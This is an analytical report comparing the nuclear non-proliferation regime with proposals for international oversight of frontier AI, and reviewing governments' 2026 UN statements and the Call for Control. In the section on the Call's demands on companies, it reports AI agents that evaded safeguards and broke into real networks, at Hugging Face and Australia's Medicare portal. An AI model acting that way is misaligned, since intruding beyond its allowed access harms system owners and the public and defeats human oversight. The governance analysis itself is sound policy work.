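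*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses the IAEA on several standards, including a standard of non-domination close to Pettit's. It rates the agency's legitimacy as adequate, because states consented to the treaty, but calls its record on non-domination "strained". Non-nuclear states have little control over how others enforce the rules against them. The agency's Board of Governors reduces this problem for some middle powers. India has never joined the NPT, but it has long held one of the seats reserved for technologically advanced countries and votes on other countries' cases. A small state without a nuclear industry gets only an occasional elected term.

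### Why states joined and stayed

The UN counts 191 states as parties to the NPT, still including North Korea. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have not joined. The treaty had less support at first. In June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the text by 95 votes to four, with 21 abstentions. Argentina and Brazil abstained and did not join until 1995 and 1998 respectively.

In 1995 the members had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. The decision required only a majority. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Canada's proposal for indefinite extension had 111 sponsors, well over half the members. A rival proposal from Indonesia had 14. Its supporters wanted renewable 25-year terms so that non-nuclear states could regularly review whether the five nuclear states had kept their side of the bargain.

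The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, avoided a vote. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, he did so by obtaining consensus that a majority supported indefinite extension. The decision was packaged with disarmament principles and a stronger review process, alongside a resolution on the Middle East. Malaysia said immediately afterwards that there had been no consensus and that a secret ballot would have produced a different result. It called indefinite extension a "carte blanche" for the nuclear powers, but said it remained committed to the treaty and considered it vital against the spread of nuclear weapons. Jordan still thought Indonesia's proposal better but deferred to the majority.

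This is strong evidence that most governments preferred an unequal treaty to none, but it does not show how freely they chose. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the American political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that the United States did much to get them to join. Countries with close ties to Washington tended to join readily, while others needed more inducement or pressure. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) goes further, treating the treaty largely as an arrangement between the superpowers to keep the bomb from everyone else.

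Some states accept nuclear controls for reassurance about their neighbours, not only because of pressure. In 1991, before either had joined the NPT, Argentina and Brazil set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites, because each wanted to know that the other was not building a bomb. The NPT offers the same reassurance about many more countries, and a government may value that even if it dislikes the privileges of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

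Some governments, including Norway's, also benefit from those privileges. MojaNorwegia's *Laureaci Pokojowego Nobla z wizytą w Norwegii* (2024) reports that Støre supported the aim of a treaty banning nuclear weapons but saw no sense in signing it while Norway had obligations to NATO. Deutschlandfunk's *Norwegen tritt atomarem französischem Schutzschirm bei* (2026) reports that Norway also placed itself under French nuclear protection in May 2026, though it will not host the weapons in peacetime. Inequality is easier to accept when the stronger state is an ally, so a Norwegian government may view the nuclear bargain more favorably than an Indian or Malaysian one does.

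### India's objection and the suppliers' club

India took part in the 1960s negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and asked for obligations on both nuclear and non-nuclear states, including limits on existing arsenals. But the treaty recognized China as a nuclear state, and China had defeated India in a war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later. India abstained from the 1968 UN vote on the treaty and has refused to join since. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". To join now, India would have to give up its weapons, unless all five recognized nuclear states agreed to change the treaty.

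In 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by meeting in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear exports. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 participating governments and decides by consensus.

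The Nuclear Suppliers Group had a good reason to exist, since India had used civilian help to make a nuclear explosive. But many developing countries disliked its methods. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised them the fullest possible exchange of technology, yet a group that most of them did not belong to was deciding what they could buy. From 1992 its members generally required a customer to put all its nuclear activities under safeguards.

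In 2008, after American lobbying, the group exempted India from that condition. India could import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and staying outside the treaty. Countries that had given up the bomb to gain such access saw India get it without doing so. India has since applied to join the group, but China has blocked its application. A government with a big enough market might conclude that it can refuse an unequal treaty and eventually get the benefits anyway, although India waited more than thirty years.

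The broadest protest came in July 2017, when a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession for everyone. The vote was 122 to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. All the nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did every NATO member except the Netherlands.

Some of the governments that voted for the nuclear weapons ban treaty were not ready to sign it. The treaty had 75 parties and 26 other signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). At least 21 of the 122 governments that voted for the text had neither signed nor joined it by then. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that participants said the treaty complements the NPT, so its members do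 not treat it as a way out of the older treaty.

Their complaint about disarmament is partly fair. In 1995 Malaysia counted about 41,200 warheads in the five arsenals, more than in 1970. In January 2025 all nine nuclear-armed states together had 12,241, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The two counts may not be exactly comparable, but the fall is about 70 per cent, more than their speeches suggest. However, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

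In May 2026, the NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the deadlock to disagreement over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Other governments had seen two nuclear-armed states bomb sites that were open to international inspectors. A state that accepts inspection of its AI facilities might reasonably ask what protection it gets in return.

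### Which parts carry over to AI

The idea of an IAEA for AI became prominent in spring 2023, when three founders of OpenAI proposed one for superintelligence and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported it. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts this history but predicts several overlapping institutions instead of a single agency. Afina and Lewis (2023) rejected the comparison in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* because AI and nuclear technology differ so much. A review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), identifies several proposals that borrow functions from multiple bodies, including the IAEA and the UN's climate panel.

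The most promising idea to borrow from nuclear control is control over a scarce physical input. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips and examine records of their use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites the NPT and the IAEA as precedents for binding, inspected limits on computing power.

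*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025) proposes an International AI Agency to monitor national rules, backed by an agreement that would bar states without a certified system of regulation from importing advanced chips. It also proposes a partnership in which the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together. The import ban would give the agency a real sanction, which the IAEA lacks. But to many importing states the plan would look like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, with the added problem that a few exporters would also be developing the technology among themselves.

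It is easier to count chips than to measure how dangerous an AI model is. A kilogram of plutonium is equally dangerous in any country, and the IAEA can weigh it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent measure, and that an agency modelled on the IAEA would lack its ability to know what is going on unless this problem were solved. The European Union treats training computation above 10²⁵ operations as a sign that a model may pose systemic risk. But developers learn to get more ability from the same computation, so a fixed threshold goes out of date. Thresholds based on tests measure ability more directly, but evaluators disagree about which tests matter, and a test can miss what a model would do with better tools. The Call for Control of September 2026 does not define its thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight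 of frontier AI models* (2026) notes.

Models are also far easier to copy than bombs. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which then needed about a decade to enrich enough uranium for a weapon. Someone who steals the weights of an AI model has the finished product and can run it on far less hardware than its training required. Inspecting data centres might therefore slow the creation of a dangerous model without stopping its spread. Developers that publish their weights make the spread even harder to stop, because no agency can recall the copies.

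Article IV depends on separating peaceful uses from military ones. The separation is imperfect even in nuclear technology, since the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if they run for longer. But inspectors can at least measure the enrichment. With AI, the same ability is often both useful and dangerous, as with Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws.

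One way to narrow the problem is to exclude most AI from international oversight. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, argues that governance efforts falter when they try to cover AI as a whole instead of the few points where national systems conflict. It considers national control of data centres largely compatible with international coordination, and treats the ambition to train frontier-class models as a separate matter. An agency that oversaw only a short list of dangerous abilities would leave poorer countries free to use ordinary models in schools and clinics.

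Private ownership need not prevent international inspection. The IAEA inspects plants belonging to power companies in Japan because the Japanese government has agreed to it and can compel them. The US government could agree to inspections of OpenAI and compel the company to accept them, if it chose to. Finding independent experts would be harder. *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), from the United Nations University, notes that a few private companies, mostly American, hold most of the safety knowledge and computing power. Many countries train nuclear physicists whom the IAEA can hire, but an AI agency would at first have to recruit from the companies it inspected or borrow staff from a few national institutes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also warns that industry could capture such an agency.

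The biggest difference is who needs inspecting. Under the NPT, inspectors mainly visit countries without nuclear weapons, to make sure they do not acquire them. For AI, the present danger comes from laboratories in the two frontier states. Norway's vice foreign minister, Andreas Motzfeldt Kravik, said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Norway courts Korea on AI, security as rules-based order frays* (2026) that even excellent Norwegian safeguards would not "amount to much", because other countries could still deploy the technology. An agency that copied the NPT's division of duties would inspect Norway but not the laboratories in California.

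### Terms that might make the bargain hold

Non-frontier states would therefore need inspection to begin with the frontier developers. That is more than the non-nuclear states obtained in 1968, but without it the agency would do little about the danger that most concerns non-frontier states. The Security Council could not be the only enforcer, because the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The agency could at least publish its findings, and members could agree in advance to bar models that fail inspection from their markets.

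Access would also have to be harder to withdraw. The United States sold India the Tarapur nuclear power station and promised to fuel it for decades, but stopped supplying the fuel after Congress tightened export law in 1978. The IAEA now keeps a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that lose their supply through no fault of their own. An AI agency could hold computing time in reserve on similar terms and publish its conditions for refusing requests. Keeping a copy of a frontier model would be riskier than keeping uranium, because a thief could use the model immediately but would have to enrich the uranium further to make a bomb.

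The IAEA's Board is a fair starting point because every region has seats and no country has a veto. An AI board that reserved places for the most advanced countries would still favour the United States and China. Poorer members would need enough elected seats, and technical staff of their own, to challenge them. The board would also have to oversee export conditions. Otherwise a group of chip suppliers could change the terms afterwards, as many developing countries believe the nuclear suppliers did.

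Malaysia argued in 1995 that non-nuclear states had their best chance to demand disarmament when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for renewal, and that extending it indefinitely would end that chance. An AI treaty that lasted ten years, and continued only if a majority judged that the frontier states had complied, would preserve a similar chance for states without frontier AI. It would also be less stable, and a company deciding whether to build an expensive data centre might dislike the uncertainty.

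Non-frontier states would have less to offer in exchange than non-nuclear states did in 1968. Countries such as Sweden and West Germany could have built a bomb then, so both superpowers valued their promise not to. Few governments today could train a frontier model, so a promise not to try would gain them little. A promise not to host developers avoiding the rules elsewhere would be more useful, especially from a country with cheap energy and large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands has something else to bargain with, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

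## What have their governments said about overseeing frontier AI?

Governments could state their own terms in September 2026, when presidents and ministers met in New York for the UN General Assembly's high-level week. At its main event, the General Debate, each country gives a speech on subjects it chooses. That week the Security Council also met to discuss frontier AI, and Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control.

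### How many countries raised AI

At the end of the General Debate, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, said that 128 delegations had addressed AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) counts 194 statements in total, so about two-thirds of them mentioned AI. The total can exceed the UN's 193 members because observers such as the Holy See also speak.

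Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital and emerging technologies, later gave a higher figure, saying that 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The two men seem to have counted different things. Rahman's figure is for delegations in a single debate, whereas Gill's is for leaders across the whole week, including the Security Council meeting. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, had its prime minister speak about AI in the Assembly and its foreign minister in the Council. Cases like this could easily account for the difference of seven.

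The figure of 128 is more useful because its scope is clear, but it measures attention to AI rather than support for oversight. President Trump used his speech to dismiss warnings about AI, so the United States is presumably among the 128.

### A part in making the rules

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from eleven governments outside China and the Western AI powers. Eleven is a small share of 128, and journalists tend to pick striking passages, so the collection shows the range of opinion better than it shows how common each opinion is.

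Türkiye made the most ambitious legal demand. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said that a common legal framework for AI was "long overdue" and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention, which would bind the states that joined it. However, a general AI convention could cover anything from school software to the training of frontier models, so supporting one does not necessarily mean supporting inspections of laboratories.

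Barbados, South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were more concerned with who writes the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said that Africa "must have a stake" in rules on the development and deployment of AI. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, warned that the digital divide must not become "an intelligence divide", and backed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance and a proposed fund for capacity-building. Both African speakers also linked AI to their countries' minerals, which might give them something to bargain with.

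These three governments accept that AI needs international rules. Mottley's argument is close to Pettit's idea of non-domination, because she asked for a share in control over the rules rather than freedom from them. But an "opportunity to shape" could mean a vote, a seat on a drafting committee or a short speaking slot. A frontier state could easily offer a speaking slot without changing its plans.

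Prime Minister Tarique Rahman of Bangladesh also warned of an AI divide, but he asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access, while Mottley asked for a say in the rules for frontier development. Rich countries could grant either request without granting the other.

### Nigeria, India and Argentina

Other governments worried that oversight, or the fear behind it, would hold them back. Vice-President Kashim Shettima of Nigeria, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but pointed to its uses in healthcare, education, farming and government. He was objecting to an approach that starts from fear, so his government could still support rules on the most dangerous models, especially if the rules came with help for the uses he listed.

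India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, defended the "right of each nation" to shape its AI industry by developing its own models and deciding how to use them. India would therefore have reason to oppose a limit on training that kept its companies behind American and Chinese ones. Independent testing would be easier to reconcile with that right, as long as everyone faced the same tests.

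India has acknowledged that AI carries risks. In *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*, India's official statement to the Security Council a year earlier, George (2025) recalled Prime Minister Narendra Modi's call for governance and standards that address risks and build trust. He also wanted the benefits to be accessible to all. The two speeches are compatible, though the later one puts more weight on national freedom.

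President Javier Milei of Argentina was the strongest opponent of regulation. He argued that government control of AI innovation would give some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He promised not to regulate in advance and offered tax incentives and limited liability for companies that use AI agents.

Milei's objection is also about domination, but he fears the power governments have over inventors, including those in their own countries. Pettit would answer that an unregulated company can dominate people too. Milei also has a commercial motive, since countries with few rules may attract AI companies that want to avoid stricter rules elsewhere. His tax incentives suggest that Argentina hopes to attract such companies.

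### Japan and South Korea

The two richest Asian governments in the collection asked for little new authority over developers. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi of Japan pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan helped launch and which already has principles and a code of conduct for companies. She also said Japan wanted to host an AI summit "at the earliest opportunity". Because Japan helped write the existing code, it has less reason than Barbados to complain of exclusion, and some reason to prefer the code to a new UN institution in which it would have one vote among 193.

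President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which people would benefit from AI through healthcare, social security, work, housing and culture. A Global AI Hub would help ensure that every country received the basic benefits. The plan focuses more on sharing benefits than on restraining developers. South Korea has its own AI developers, so it may hope to supply some of the technology.

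### The Security Council session

On 23 September, France held a meeting on frontier AI as president of the Security Council. The Council had discussed AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. In New York the same day (24 September in Australia), Prime Minister Albanese disclosed the Medicare breach.

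France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to obtain, which would make AI a matter of international security. Before the meeting, an unnamed European diplomat stressed a different danger, that AI might slip out of control in ways that affect international security. The diplomat said such issues fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate", according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. The mandate matters because the Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. But 178 members have no seat on it, and five of those that do can veto its resolutions. The Council could therefore give most governments strong protection, but they would have little control over it.

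In 2026 the ten elected members of the UN Security Council were Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Flexes Diplomatic Muscle At UN* (2026). Counting Britain, France and Russia, 13 of the 15 members were states without frontier AI.

Britain spoke most directly about how companies develop models. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Miliband called for rigorous testing of frontier models and a system of assurance covering their development. He said governments could not "outsource to private companies" their duty to protect the public, and needed to be able to see and assess what AI companies were doing. He also said countries should strengthen their defences because some misuse would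 happen anyway.

Miliband was worried about leaving safety to companies, but he showed little sign of fearing American power. He said Britain's AI Security Institute worked "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading laboratories. Britain planned to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a single set of global principles and standards. Miliband spoke of benefits for the Global South, but most countries in the Global South do not belong to the G20.

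According to The Straits Times, the Congolese foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards that they had not properly helped to write. Her objection applies to safety standards from friendly governments as much as to products from foreign companies. The Congolese government used the Assembly to ask for resources and the Council to ask for influence over standards.

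The company chiefs who briefed the Council used similar language. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the gap between a few countries and the rest. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). If the head of a leading American developer can criticise concentrated power, such criticism is easy to make, and it is better evidence of a government's views when the government also explains what arrangement it would refuse.

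The Security Council did not become a regulator. The United States opposed global governance of AI, while China called for closer cooperation. In November, during Latvia's presidency, its ambassador said that the Council did not intend to write global AI rules and that this remained the General Assembly's task, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. This gives every country a voice in the rules, but the Assembly's resolutions are generally not binding.

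### Pakistan's gatekeeping argument

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, gave the fullest account of how a country could both want restraint and distrust it. He spoke at the September session, after several people in the AI industry had called for slower frontier development. Jahangir and Hendrix report that he took these calls seriously but added, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping."

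Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports the rest of Dar's argument. He said that people must keep control over how they design and develop AI systems, and must limit the speed and nature of the systems' future capabilities. But he warned that if a few countries or companies set the pace while restrictions held others back, existing inequalities would grow, and a safety policy could become a policy of exclusion. He concluded that because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, decisions about those risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". He wanted open forums under the UN in which all states could take part.

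Dar's objection depends on whom the limits would bind. It would hardly apply if American and Chinese companies stopped training stronger models for two years while everyone else carried on, because Pakistan would lose nothing and the gap between its developers and the leaders might shrink. It would apply if the leaders stopped at their present level and also barred others from buying enough chips to reach it, because the gap would then last at least as long as the ban.

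The first plan might not last. If developers elsewhere could continue, they would eventually reach the dangerous level themselves, or the leading companies might move their work abroad. A lasting limit would have to cover anyone who came close to the frontier, including Pakistan if it ever did. Dar's demand for universal participation makes sense as a response, because it would give Pakistan a say in when the limits applied to it and when they ended.

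In September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Council that AI must not become a tool of "coercion, or technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. In the November 2026 debate, Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that measures in the name of technological security must not block other countries' access to technology and infrastructure, according to a Turkish report, *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. He also said that all states, particularly developing countries, kept the right to use technology for peaceful purposes.

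The last point closely resembles Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Pakistan has never joined. Pakistan is one of nine nuclear-armed states, so it speaks about technology controls partly as a country that other governments have tried to restrict. In the same debate, Shah asked that decisions to use nuclear weapons remain under human control and that nobody use AI to target nuclear command systems, according to Anews' *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control* (2026). A state could accept all of these limits on military uses of AI without letting anyone inspect its model developers.

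Pakistan's position is somewhat inconsistent. Dar objected to decisions by a few capitals, but he praised a Chinese-led plan for a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which may be open to the same objection. Pakistan is a founding member, and he may have thought this would give it more influence than it would have in an American-led arrangement. Pakistan's repeated statements over 14 months are still good evidence that it fears exclusion, whatever it would accept in practice.

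### The Fudan typology

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already tried to explain such differences. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report for China's World AI Conference in July, classifies countries by their capability and what they mainly want. It grades capability as weak, medium or medium-high, based on infrastructure, research, capital, skills and public institutions. It has no "high" grade because almost no country in the Global South comes near the United States or China in all these areas.

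They assess a government's orientation from its strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships, and warn against relying on a few diplomatic statements. To place a country, they consult at least two or three kinds of capability data, examine its priorities and then cross-check the result, allowing for mixed cases. They concentrate on four combinations:

- Development-first countries have low to medium capability and want AI mainly for farming, health, education and public services. Most African Union members are in this group, including Nigeria and Kenya.
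- Rule-balancing countries have medium capability and use flexible regional guidelines to avoid committing themselves to one foreign model of regulation. The main examples are members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.
- Sovereignty-shaping countries have medium-high capability and want their own rules, infrastructure and influence. They include India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye and, on some issues, South Africa.
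- External-embedding countries have weak capability and tend to adopt rules from the European Union, UNESCO or regional organisations. Cai and Guan put most Pacific and Caribbean states here.

Jaishankar's speech fits the sovereignty-shaping type almost perfectly. Shettima's fits the development-first type. Cai and Guan say its members accept that AI has risks but resist reducing its governance to frontier safety and costly compliance. None of the eleven governments in the Tech Policy Press collection belongs to ASEAN, so those speeches are not evidence for or against the rule-balancing type.

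Barbados fits Cai and Guan's typology badly. As a Caribbean country it belongs among the states that mostly take rules from others, yet Mottley demanded that every state help to shape them. Cai and Guan have a reasonable reply, that these states lack the capability to shape rules, not the will. Mottley's speech may show what Barbados wants, while the typology describes what it can achieve. In that case, a country's type is a poor guide to its attitude, even if it predicts its influence.

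Türkiye fits Cai and Guan's account less well, because it is a sovereignty-shaping state that asked for a universal convention. They expect such states to use multilateral platforms to influence the agenda, which partly explains the request, but a binding convention would also limit the autonomy these states are supposed to value. Saudi Arabia, in the same group, called during the November debate for clear disclosure of AI systems' capabilities, limits and risks, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN*. Disclosure could increase the autonomy of a country that buys advanced systems from abroad by reducing its reliance on the supplier's word.

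Pakistan, Bangladesh and Argentina do not appear in the report's table of selected countries. Milei's government would be hard to place anyway, because it mainly wants less regulation and the four orientations are development, safety, autonomy and regional cooperation. Pakistan would be a mixed case at best, because Dar combined safety, access and UN cooperation in one speech.

The grades of capability are also open to dispute. In Cai and Guan's data, Uruguay ranks 55th in the world for government readiness to use AI, ahead of South Africa at 65th and Mexico at 77th, and a larger share of its people use the internet. Yet Uruguay is in the weak-capability group, while the other two are in the strongest. Mexico and South Africa have many more data centres and much larger markets, which may justify the grouping, but a country's type then depends a good deal on the size of its economy.

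The Fudan researchers Cai and Guan conclude that inclusion depends less on seats in the discussions than on countries' ability to evaluate models, regulate purchases and obtain computing power. They have a point, because a delegate who cannot assess a safety test has little to contribute to a discussion of its result. However, Mottley, Lamola and Wagner asked for a part in making the rules, which they valued for its own sake, and more computing power would not give them that. Cai and Guan are more convincing when they doubt that the Global South will soon act as a single bloc, since Nigeria, India and Barbados gave three different accounts of what was wrong with the present arrangements.

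### Frontier development or something else?

Only a few of these speeches addressed oversight of frontier development. Dar discussed its pace, Miliband discussed testing and access to information about companies' work, and Jaishankar claimed a right to develop models. Lamola mentioned rules on development as well as deployment, but mainly asked for Africa to have a share in writing them. Milei opposed regulating innovation in general. Most of the others spoke about access, public services, inequality or AI as a whole.

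The Straits Times quotes Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, as warning that badly governed AI could deepen inequality, expose critical systems, displace workers and leave developing countries "dependent on technologies and ...". Of these dangers, the exposure of critical systems is closest to disorder, and dependence is closest to domination.

The table classifies the September statements quoted or described above. The judgements are necessarily rough.

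| Government | Main subject | Fear of disorder | Fear of domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Pace of frontier development, and who controls it | Clear | Clear |
| Belize | Inequality, jobs, security and dependence | Clear | Clear |
| Britain | Frontier testing and transparency | Clear | Of companies, partly |
| Barbados | A say in the rules | Slight | Clear |
| South Africa | An African role in the rules | Slight | Clear |
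| DR Congo | Access and a say in standards | Slight | Clear |
| India | National models | Slight | Implied |
| Nigeria | Useful applications | Acknowledged but played down | Implied |
| Argentina | Freedom from regulation | Slight | Of regulators |
| Türkiye | A UN convention | Implied | Slight |
| Japan | Existing international code | Implied | Slight |
| South Korea | Shared benefits | Slight | Of exclusion only |
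| Bangladesh | Access to technology | Slight | Of exclusion only |

Two of the 13 governments clearly expressed fears of both disorder and domination, and Britain came close. Six others spoke more about the power of other people or states than about accidents, misuse or loss of control. Of these, Barbados, South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo objected mainly to rules made without them, while India, Nigeria and Argentina worried more about limits on what they could build or use. The two fears do not describe the remaining four governments well. Two of them, South Korea and Bangladesh, were mainly concerned with sharing the benefits, which a government can want without having either fear.

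The September speeches therefore only partly support the claim that non-frontier states welcome protection but fear domination. The claim works best as a description of the whole group, in which some governments stress the risks of frontier AI and others stress domination. It also fits the individual reasoning of Pakistan and Belize, but most of the other governments said less about frontier risks than it implies.

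A government may also act on a fear that it leaves out of a short speech. Mottley spoke in New York mainly about having a say, but two months later Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to Global Issues, its agenda included a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Hosting such a meeting takes money, staff and diplomatic effort, so it is better evidence than the speech that Barbados wants protection from these risks as well as a say.

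## Which governments have called for an international institution, and which have held back?

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in New York on 21 September 2026. Other leaders could sign its fixed text or decline, whereas in a speech they could choose their own words. The Paris Call in November gave them another text to sign. Two weeks later, a summit in Barbados ended with an appeal that did not require signatures.

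### What the Call for Control asks for

The President of Finland published the text, which is less than a page long. Its signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in all regions access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". They also want UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

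The demand on companies has two weaknesses. First, a company can choose to test its own systems, but only a government can require its competitors to do the same, and the leaders did not promise to pass such laws. Second, testing before deployment may come too late. The leaders cited AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards and entered real computer networks. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal in June was an internal version. Neither had been released to the public, so a test just before release would not have prevented either intrusion.

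The leaders also want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". That aim is modest, because leaving the gap as wide as it is now would meet it. The promise of trusted evaluation is more useful to a poor country, because a health ministry in Nairobi, for example, would depend less on the seller's word if it could get an independent test of a foreign model. But the text includes no commitment to provide access to chips or models, and it leaves open who would decide on restrictions, which was Pakistan's main worry.

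"Explore creating" commits a signatory to very little. A government could attend one meeting, decide that the idea was impractical and still have kept its word. The statement sets no deadline or budget, and Hindustan Times notes that it is not binding and creates neither an agency nor a global testing regime. Even the weak disarmament article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires negotiations in good faith. *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026) reports that experts in Norway called the appeal toothless and that Professor Morten Goodwin said it had no real power. They are right about its legal force, but the soft wording probably helped governments as different as those of Germany, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates to sign the statement.

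The two initiators did not insist on the UN either. DCNews reports that Støre told Politico he would be very happy to see the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency take up the subject, because both groups are more focused than the UN. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China. But Barbados and the Democratic Republic of the Congo do not have seats of their own there, so moving the talks to the G20 would deny them the role in rule-making they asked for in New York.

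### The first signatories

The 22 leaders who signed at the launch represented 20 states and the European Commission. The table groups the states by region. It uses the World Bank's 2025 income groups and counts NATO members and Australia as having a defence treaty with the United States.

| Region | States | High-income | US defence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway | 6 | 6 |
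| Rest of Europe | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, Netherlands, Spain | 4 | 3 |
| Türkiye and the Gulf | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| Rest of Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Kazakhstan, Singapore | 2 | 1 |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa | 0 | 0 |
| North America | Canada | 1 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Most of the 20 signatories are rich countries, and more than half are European. Kenya is the only lower-middle-income state, and no low-income state signed. Five of the 20 (Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates) belong to the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, which has 134 members. Together the 20 states have about half a billion people, roughly a third of India's population.

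The Call also brought in few of the 118 states that had taken part in none of the seven earlier AI initiatives the UN's advisory body counted. At most two of its first 20 supporters, probably Bahrain and Kazakhstan, came from that group.

Many of the larger middle powers did not sign at the launch. Of the 17 G20 countries other than the United States and China, only five did: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye.

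More surprisingly, twelve of the 20 rely on an American promise of defence, yet they asked for outside evaluation of a largely American industry. Two days later, the United States opposed global governance of AI at the Security Council. Because the twelve signed voluntarily, their signatures are reasonably good evidence that they want protection from frontier AI, even if they promised little. As allies, they may also have felt safe enough to annoy the United States slightly, while a country without a defence treaty might not have.

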